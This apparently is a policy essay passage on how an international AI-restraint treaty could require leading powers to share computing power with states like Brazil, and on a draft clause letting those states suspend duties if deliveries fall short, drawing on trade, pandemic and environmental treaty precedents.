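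The choice of test still matters. In March 2026, Stanford HAI found the leading companies close together in ratings based on users' votes. Anthropic had 1,503 points and Alibaba 1,449, which means users would prefer Anthropic's model about 58% of the time. At the end of that month, Epoch AI's index put the best Chinese model about nine points, or roughly eight months, behind the best American one. Brazil would prefer to use the index, while a provider would favor the users' votes.

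The tests can also change after the treaty is signed. According to *Our latest work*, Epoch AI adopted a new statistical method for its index on November 4, 2026. A treaty should specify which version applies and who may replace it; otherwise, a technical revision could put a provider in default. Inspectors would also need to test the model through ordinary Brazilian accounts, so that the provider could not submit a better model than the one Brazilian users get.

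All these trends come from a world without a treaty. If a ban on large training runs worked, the best models would improve much more slowly, and even a year's delay would harm Brazil less. The computing power available to run the models would then matter more.

### Computing time, price and money

Computing time is easy to meter and could be measured in H100-hours (one standard Nvidia chip running for one hour). But a fixed amount becomes a smaller share of the world's computing capacity as that capacity grows. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity in AI chips grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, if Brazil's fixed allotment were 1% of world capacity when it signed, it would be less than 0.4% a year later and about 0.15% after two years.

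Raw computing power is also a poor guide to how much useful work a chip can do. Running AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, depends heavily on memory and on how fast chips communicate. By Epoch AI's estimate, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while its raw capacity grew 2.6-fold, so the average unit of raw computing power became about 1.8 times as useful for running agents. A provider could keep Brazil on last year's chips and deliver all 100 units, but Brazil would get only about 57% of the agent work that 100 average units could do.

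A data center would be an even worse unit, because data centers differ so much in computing capacity. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Providers have good reason to keep the chips at home, because hosting the computing power themselves lets them prevent smuggling and check that customers are not training banned models. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. If the computing power were hosted abroad, Brazil would have to accept that a foreign government might learn what Brazilian companies and ministries were doing.

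A price limit raises a different problem. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, find that the cost of reaching a given test score has fallen about 13-fold a year. Suppose the United States promises to run a billion tasks a year for Brazil at the level of today's best model, and this costs $100 million in the first year. At that rate, the United States could keep its promise for less than $8 million a year later, and for about $600,000 after two years.

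The decline also slows over time, which the average obscures. Costs fall 75-fold a year soon after a model first reaches a given level, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability before competitors catch up. They also warn that test scores are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market.

If the United States instead promised $100 million a year, the value of the pledge would depend on which models Brazil needed. After a year, Brazil could buy 13 times as much work of the original quality. But *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the cost of running frontier models rises three- to 18-fold a year, so if Brazil always used the newest model, the same money would buy only a third to an eighteenth as much use in the second year.

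Promises of money are the simplest to verify, as long as the treaty excludes relabeled aid and counts only the part of a loan that amounts to a gift. Their main weakness is scale. A one-gigawatt data center costs about $38 billion to build, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, so $100 million would pay for about a quarter of 1% of one. Money is also of limited use if the treaty stops Brazil from buying the chips it wants.

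### Staff, safety tools and weights

Counting only the graduates who still work in AI in Brazil two years later would hold the provider responsible for those who leave because of Brazilian salaries. The two sides could split the responsibility by counting everyone who passes an agreed examination and reporting separately how many stay. Providers would also worry that these engineers could later help Brazil build a banned system.

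Safety tools include tests for dangerous abilities and software that monitors for misuse. A provider benefits when these tools work in Brazil, because they make an accident or attack there less likely. Sharing them is therefore the promise a provider is most likely to keep, but it is a poor reward for Brazil's restraint. If the treaty let a provider substitute safety tools for computing time it owed, the provider could meet much of its obligation by protecting itself.

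Brazil would value model weights most, and the provider would be least willing to share them. As a compromise, the provider could hand over weights only once they are, say, 12 months old. But Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best free models able to run on a home computer's graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier. Year-old weights would therefore be worth little unless the treaty ended the supply of free models.

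### Existing proposals and offers

Researchers usually discuss such promises as benefit sharing. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) divides the options into sharing the resources needed to build AI, access to finished systems, and the money made from those systems. It leaves open which governments should be responsible for what, so the options are not yet duties.

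Dennis and colleagues also suggest that leading states could make access depend on a country's compliance with safety rules. This condition favors the provider, because a country such as Brazil would lose access if it broke the rules but would still have to follow them if access never came. They recognize that powerful states could use benefit sharing to coerce weaker ones, and that it could be redundant if markets would spread AI anyway. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are already available in most countries, so a treaty should count only what Brazil could not otherwise have bought on the same terms.

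Governments have made several offers, but few are specific enough to measure:

- **United Nations:** In February 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres called for a $3 billion global fund to build AI capacity in developing countries. Contributions would be voluntary, so no government would owe a particular share. The whole fund would cover about 8% of the cost of a one-gigawatt data center.
- **United States:** In July 2025 President Trump ordered a program to export complete packages of American chips, models and software. The order gave officials 90 days to set up the program, but it promised no country any particular amount. It is also mainly a plan to sell AI, not to give it away.
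- **China:** In September 2024 the government promised ten AI training programs for developing countries by the end of 2025. This has both a number and a date, but the unit is a program, which could be a year of instruction or a short seminar. In July 2025 China also proposed a world AI cooperation organization, without committing itself to a quantity of computing power.
- **India:** At the AI summit it hosted in February 2026, India promoted a charter on spreading access to AI. The charter is voluntary and sets no amount for any government to provide.

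Scholefield and colleagues observe that many international AI initiatives rest on voluntary commitments or broad principles. Brazil could not have used any of these initiatives to prove by a certain date that a particular government owed it more computing power.

### The Pandemic Agreement's share of production

The World Health Organization's Pandemic Agreement, which governments adopted in May 2025, contains a much more precise promise. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic data of dangerous pathogens, and manufacturers that joined the system would share the vaccines, treatments and tests developed in response. Under Article 12, in the text published by "The World and Japan" Database (2025), each participating manufacturer would sign a contract giving the WHO access to a target of 20% of its output as it is produced during a pandemic emergency. At least 10% of production must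 be donated, and the rest of the WHO's share is for sale at affordable prices.

A company making 50 million doses a month would therefore donate at least 5 million and aim to reserve another 5 million for sale to the WHO. Both amounts would rise in proportion to its output. Governing Pandemics Snapshot (2025) describes the fixed share as one of developing countries' key requests. But the 20% total is only a target, and the duty applies only to manufacturers that participate.

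An AI treaty could use the same method. Suppose an American company has 1 million units of computing capacity for running models and must reserve 2% of it, or 20,000 units, for restrained parties. If its capacity then grew 4.6-fold, the reserved amount would rise to 92,000 units. A fixed promise of 20,000 units would then be only 0.4% of the total.

The company would have a reason to understate its total, perhaps by classifying some chips as research equipment. *Pre-IGWG7 informals outcomes* (2026), a summary of talks that ended that July, reports a similar worry among some negotiators of the Pandemic Agreement, who fear that users of pathogen data will call themselves non-commercial while profiting from it. Computing capacity may be easier to check, because a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues drafted would already require inspectors to know where every large cluster is.

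A duty to provide a share of computing capacity should also limit how old the models may be, because otherwise the provider could offer plenty of computing time on obsolete models. The share is still necessary, because under an age limit alone the provider could offer its newest model with a quota so small that hardly anyone in Brazil could use it.

The Pandemic Agreement also puts pathogen sharing and benefit sharing "on an equal footing" and requires all parts of the sharing system to start at the same time. An AI treaty that copied this rule would not require Brazil to shut down its data centers years before receiving anything.

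Governments have not yet agreed how to carry out this bargain. They left the details to an annex, and the agreement cannot open for signature until they adopt that annex. They missed their May 2026 deadline, and the World Health Assembly extended the talks until its 2027 meeting or an earlier special session, according to PAHO, the WHO's regional office for the Americas. In November, a Brazilian ambassador at the talks reported considerable progress on both access and benefits (News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026)). The annex was still unfinished, but countries repeated their aim of completing it by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

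The main dispute should be familiar to Brazil. South Centre's *Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System Implementing the Equal Footing Requirement* (2026) complained that a March draft gave countries binding duties to provide pathogens but no duties to share benefits. Some negotiators want companies to commit themselves before they receive any samples or data. Third World Network reports that they told the others the system needs "real certainty, at the point of access". By July, delegates had agreed that benefit-sharing duties should come from contracts, but not on when users would have to sign them. There was also little support for one fixed percentage in health emergencies less serious than a pandemic. A percentage in the main text therefore did not settle who would owe what, or from when.

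### Models that private companies own

The American government does not own the country's leading AI models, so it could argue that it cannot force companies to share them, as rich governments argued in 1990 about patents on substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals. A treaty could follow the Pandemic Agreement by having each company sign a contract with an international body. The contract should bind any later owner of the company, since a sale could otherwise end Brazil's access.

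Companies would need a reason to sign. In the pathogen talks, some delegates doubted that access to samples would be enough of an incentive when companies could get them elsewhere. A government can offer AI companies a stronger incentive. If the treaty required companies to get its permission to operate large data centers, the government could grant permission only to those that reserved capacity for restrained parties.

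Brazil would be safer if the United States itself were responsible for delivering the computing power. The U.S. government could then decide whether to regulate companies, pay them or build its own data centers, but a company's refusal would not excuse a shortfall. If the United States promised 100 units of computing power costing $15 billion a year and delivered 60, it could owe Brazil $6 billion for the rest. The payment would be only a stopgap if nobody else was allowed to sell comparable computing power, because Brazil could not use the money to replace what was missing.

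Private ownership can also limit the evidence available to treaty parties. In 2026 METR received unusually extensive access to Anthropic to study how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR could still share its main conclusions and disclose that material had been redacted. That is a reasonable arrangement for a voluntary study, but Brazil would struggle to prove a default if the provider's companies had the right to remove the evidence. A treaty could let inspectors show confidential evidence to an arbitrator without publishing it.

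### Models withheld for safety

Suppose an American company discovers that its newest model can help amateurs make a dangerous virus, so it withholds the model from everyone. If this counted as a failure to share access, the United States would have to either share a dangerous model or free Brazil from its obligation of restraint. A treaty meant to reduce danger should not force that choice, so it needs an exception for models withheld from everyone.

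The exception would be easy to abuse if the 90-day delay began only with a public release. The company could use the model to write its own software for a year, or supply it to the American military, without starting the delay. At the rate of progress METR measured, Brazilians could then be limited to tasks a tenth as long as those the company was completing in private. The delay should therefore start when anyone first uses the model for productive work. Safety testing would not count, provided the treaty limited its length and the number of participants.

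The provider might also restrict a model to approved laboratories, all of them American. A fair rule would apply the same security requirements everywhere and let Brazilian laboratories qualify. If only some of the model's abilities are dangerous, the provider could offer a version that refuses requests to use them, as long as independent tests showed that it performed ordinary work as well as the domestic version.

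Someone other than the company would have to confirm the danger. The treaty could appoint evaluators from several countries, including some without leading AI companies, and let them study the model at the company's own site. Their confirmation might last six months, after which the company would have to show that the danger remained. The company would object that more people would learn about the model's most dangerous abilities. That is a good reason to keep the group small, but it doesn't justify letting the company judge its own excuse.

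Safety could justify withholding a particular model, but rarely everything else. Brazil should still receive its full 100 units of computing time, with the best model that is safe to share. Otherwise a provider could use one dangerous model as an excuse to deliver nothing.

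## Whether AI restraint could lawfully be suspended

States can lawfully agree that a duty to hold back on AI will be suspended if promised access doesn't arrive. Article 57 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state suspend a treaty "in conformity with the provisions of the treaty" (text published by Britain's foreign ministry, FCDO 1980), and Article 60 doesn't override a treaty's own provisions on breach. A treaty could therefore release Brazil, for example, from its duty if it received 40% less computing power than promised, without anyone having to prove a material breach. Brazil would then have no treaty duty to hold back on AI, which is the position of every state today.

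By default, if Brazil suspended the treaty toward the United States and China, it would still owe Argentina restraint, but a treaty can provide otherwise. If the text says that Brazil's release applies toward every member, Argentina agrees to that by joining. A later deal among only some members would not be enough unless the treaty allows such deals. Article 58 otherwise lets a few parties suspend a treaty among themselves only if the other members keep their rights, and Argentina would lose the restraint it was owed.

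Without a clause, Brazil would have to rely on the contested general law of breach, countermeasures and withheld performance, and it would probably lose. Its case would be much stronger if a provider had broken the limits itself. A secret American training run far above the ceiling might radically change every member's position and so let Brazil suspend its duties under Article 60, but late delivery of computing power almost certainly would not.

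### A draft clause

In plain words, the clause could read:

1. From January 1, 2032, the provider parties shall make 100 units of computing power available to each restrained party.
2. A restrained party that receives less than 95 units may give written notice to all members. It shall state the shortfall, the steps it has taken to obtain delivery, and the duties it proposes to suspend.
3. A panel of arbitrators shall rule on the shortfall within 90 days of the notice. Nobody may extend this period without the restrained party's consent.
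4. If the panel misses the deadline, the restrained party may rely on its own figure until the panel rules, but it may not begin step (c) below.
5. While the shortfall lasts, the restrained party may suspend the following duties toward all members, and no others:
   - (a) at once, its duties to open its market to the providers' AI companies and to pay into the treaty's budget;
   - (b) after 60 more days, its duty to keep data centers switched off, up to the size of the shortfall;
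   - (c) after another 120 days, its duty to obtain foreign approval for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP on those machines.
6. As missing units arrive, the restrained party shall switch off the same number of its own within 30 days. Once it receives all 100, it shall resume every duty within 30 days. The providers shall also make up what they failed to deliver.

The access duty's fixed quantity comes from the Pandemic Agreement, and its date comes from the Trade Facilitation Agreement. The notice, including its account of steps already taken, follows UNEP's text of Article 5 of the Montreal Protocol.

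The closest precedent for the time limit and the default is the 2020 trade agreement between the European Union and Britain. If one side's labor, environmental or subsidy rules diverge so far from the other's that trade or investment suffers, the other may take "rebalancing measures" under Article 411 (text in IELP Blog, *A Few Quick Thoughts on the "Rebalancing" Provisions*, 2020; final numbering from EU Law Analysis, 2021). The two sides first consult for up to 14 days. If the side facing the measures then asks for arbitration, the tribunal has 30 days from its creation to rule. If the tribunal misses that deadline, the other side may take the measures three days later.

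The other side may then respond with proportionate countermeasures until the tribunal rules. The draft AI clause leaves out this right to respond, because the obvious American response would be to cut off the 60 units Brazil still had. The precedent is also imperfect because rebalancing is a response to a lawful change of policy, not a broken promise. According to the IELP Blog, review by neutral arbitrators before rebalancing measures take effect could seriously limit their use. That limit is an advantage for AI restraint, though it may be a drawback in a trade agreement.

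The Iran nuclear deal's deadlines were looser because participants could extend its 15-day stages by consensus, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The Dispute Resolution Mechanism That Could Lead to the Snap Back* (2020). The UN Security Council declared that the deal set no precedent for other states or for principles of international law. Negotiators can copy the deal's default rule, but they can't cite it as proof that states accept a general right to suspend.

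The draft adapts its order of suspension from the World Trade Organization's dispute rules (available on EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database). Under those rules, a member that wins a case should first retaliate in the sector where it was harmed. It may turn to another sector, and then to another agreement, only if the narrower response is impractical or ineffective. The draft also uses a fixed order, but ranks duties by danger. The trade rules are also a precedent for permanent limits, since members can't get permission to suspend a duty if a trade agreement forbids the suspension.

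The duty to resume suspended obligations has two sources. Under the trade rules, retaliation must stop once the state that lost the dispute complies or provides another solution. Under Article 72 of the Vienna Convention, parties that have suspended a treaty must not obstruct its return to operation in the meantime. For example, Brazil could not reasonably sell its restarted chips abroad and then claim that it had none left to switch off.

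### Three states and a 40-unit shortfall

Suppose Brazil, Indonesia and Mexico have each switched off 100 units of their own, and each has received 60 units from the United States and China by the deadline. They give notice together on January 5, and the panel takes its full 90 days. The same dates apply to all three, so the table shows Brazil's case.

| Date in 2032 | What happens | What Brazil may or must do |
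|---|---|---|
| January 1 | Deliveries stand at 60 units | Keep all its duties |
| January 5 | The three states give notice | Keep all its duties |
| April 4 | The panel confirms a shortfall of 40 | May close its market to the providers' AI companies and stop budget payments |
| June 3 | Deliveries still stand at 60 | May restart 40 units |
| July 1 | Deliveries reach 80 | Must switch off 20 units by July 31 |
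| September 1 | Deliveries reach 100 | Must switch off the other 20, reopen its market and resume payments by October 1 |

In June, Brazil has the 100 units the bargain promised, 60 from the providers and 40 of its own. Step (c) would have opened on October 1, but the shortfall is gone by then. The providers still owe Brazil for the delay. They were 40 units short for six months and 20 short for two, which is equivalent to about 23 units for a year. They could settle the debt by supplying 123 units for the next 12 months, though they might fairly ask for a deduction for the weeks when Brazil ran its own machines.

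If the panel had missed its deadline, the dates up to June 3 would have been the same, but it would have had 60 extra days to correct an exaggerated claim before any data center restarted. If the panel found that ten of the missing units were idle because Brazil had refused to connect them, Brazil could restart only 30.

Throughout the suspension, Brazil must keep declaring its chips and admitting inspectors. It still may not train a model above 10^24 FLOP, do research that the treaty bans, or pass chips, model weights or restricted methods to states outside the treaty. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) recommends stopping the spread of systems that could automate restricted research, as a second line of defense in case someone builds them. Once shared, copies of such a system would remain in circulation even after Brazil had switched everything off again.

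Inspection matters most, because a data center that may lawfully run existing models can also train a forbidden one. If a unit is 5,000 H100 chips, 40 units working together at half their peak speed would perform about 2 × 10^20 operations a second and reach the ceiling of 10^24 operations in less than an hour and a half. Monthly visits would be useless, so inspectors would have to be on site around the clock, or the treaty would have to require hardware that prevented large training runs.

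### Yearly meetings and four-month data centers

Finke's July 2026 study of exit from AI agreements covers nuclear, biological, naval and environmental treaties. None of them sets criteria for ending the treaty entirely. They mostly regulate what happens when one state wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

For AI, Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organization would work out when members could safely relax the limits. If members could not agree on its proposals, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. Members would have to give four months' notice to withdraw, which matches the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far. This is short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in earlier research. The four-month notice period depends on today's building times. The fastest planned gigawatt-scale data center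 would take 12 months, while smaller ones may become quicker to build.

If a yearly meeting like the Montreal Protocol's had to decide Brazil's case, and Brazil gave notice a month after one meeting, it would wait 11 months for the next. In that time, a company building at the four-month pace could finish two data centers in succession and most of a third. At the pace METR measured in 2026, the length of the tasks AI systems can complete would grow about eightfold in 11 months, but would not quite double in 90 days. A working treaty would slow that progress, but a yearly meeting would still be a poor way to decide who may switch on a data center. The review conferences in Scher and colleagues' draft would be worse, because they are held every three years.

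With four months' notice, Brazil could leave the treaty on May 5, about a month before the suspension clause let it restart anything. It would lose its 60 units, but an angry government might accept that. Negotiators who want states to use the clause should therefore make withdrawal slower than suspension. Finke would omit the right to withdraw if no state outside the agreement could realistically develop frontier AI. Brazil would then need a suspension clause even more, because it would have no other lawful response.

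### The case against a clause

The clause would allow some of the activity the treaty exists to prevent. If Scher and colleagues are right about superintelligence, a broken promise about computing power is a bad reason to move any closer to it. They note that the computation needed to reach a given ability level has fallen about threefold a year. If that continued for five years despite a ban on research, a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what now takes 243 times as much. Step (c) might therefore be dangerous by 2032 even if it looked harmless when Brazil signed.

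In partial reply, the clause never releases a state from the ceiling, and the draft treaty already provides for lowering the ceiling as methods improve. Step (c) would shrink with it. Negotiators could also delete step (c). Brazil would then lose some leverage but could still close its market and run existing models. The reply is weaker for step (b). A government that expelled the inspectors would be violating the treaty with or without the clause, but if its machines were already running, other states would have much less time to react.

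Another objection is that the United States and China may refuse to sign. In 1990 rich countries refused to make poorer countries' obligations strictly conditional on technology transfer because they feared a loophole, and in the 1960s the nuclear powers refused to tie non-proliferation to disarmament. An American president also cannot guarantee that a later Congress will pay for Brazil's computing power, so even a sincere government might hesitate to let Brazil's restraint depend on that funding.

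But both countries already accept the World Trade Organization's rules on retaliation, and step (a) is similar. A provider that expects to deliver gives up little by agreeing to step (a), and gains a cap on what Brazil may do in response. Steps (b) and (c) affect security, where the precedents favor the skeptics. A treaty with only step (a) may be the most Brazil could get.

Leading powers could also object to the access duty because wider access might spread dangerous abilities. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* relies partly on security at AI companies and on norms against releasing weights, but offering computing time on the provider's own servers is compatible with both.

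### The case for a clause

The main argument for a suspension clause is that states may not join without one. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it as an unfair attempt to preserve American dominance, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). The paper warns that a club of technologically advanced states could create similar divisions over AI.

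The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a counterexample, because nearly every state has joined it and stayed without a clause making its obligations conditional on the nuclear powers' performance. If governments come to see advanced AI as most of them see nuclear weapons, they will not need such a clause to keep them in an AI treaty.

India's record, however, suggests that a conditional clause can help persuade a state to join a treaty. India stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lacked the link to disarmament that India wanted, and built nuclear weapons, but it joined the Montreal Protocol after winning the wording of Article 5. The two cases differ in many ways, and India had separate security reasons for wanting a bomb. Still, a clause probably matters most to states like India, which could build the technology themselves and doubt that they will receive what they were promised. Those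 are also the states whose absence would most weaken an AI treaty.

Current proposals give disadvantaged states reason to doubt that they will receive the benefits. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes an American-led partnership that would train a frontier model and give users in participating states access to it. It discusses access for other countries, such as those of the Global South, in a footnote. The footnote makes a useful comparison to the protocols to the biodiversity convention, which can be read as trading shared benefits for developing countries' genetic resources or their cooperation on biosafety. States could also trade restraint in AI for benefits, but a state that has already given its restraint needs some way to respond if the benefits don't come.

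A suspension clause could also keep aggrieved states from leaving. If Brazil suspends under the draft, the inspectors stay and the ceiling on training still applies, whereas both protections may end if it withdraws. The harsh exit terms in Scher and colleagues' draft might well stop Brazil from leaving, but they would also give governments a strong reason not to join.
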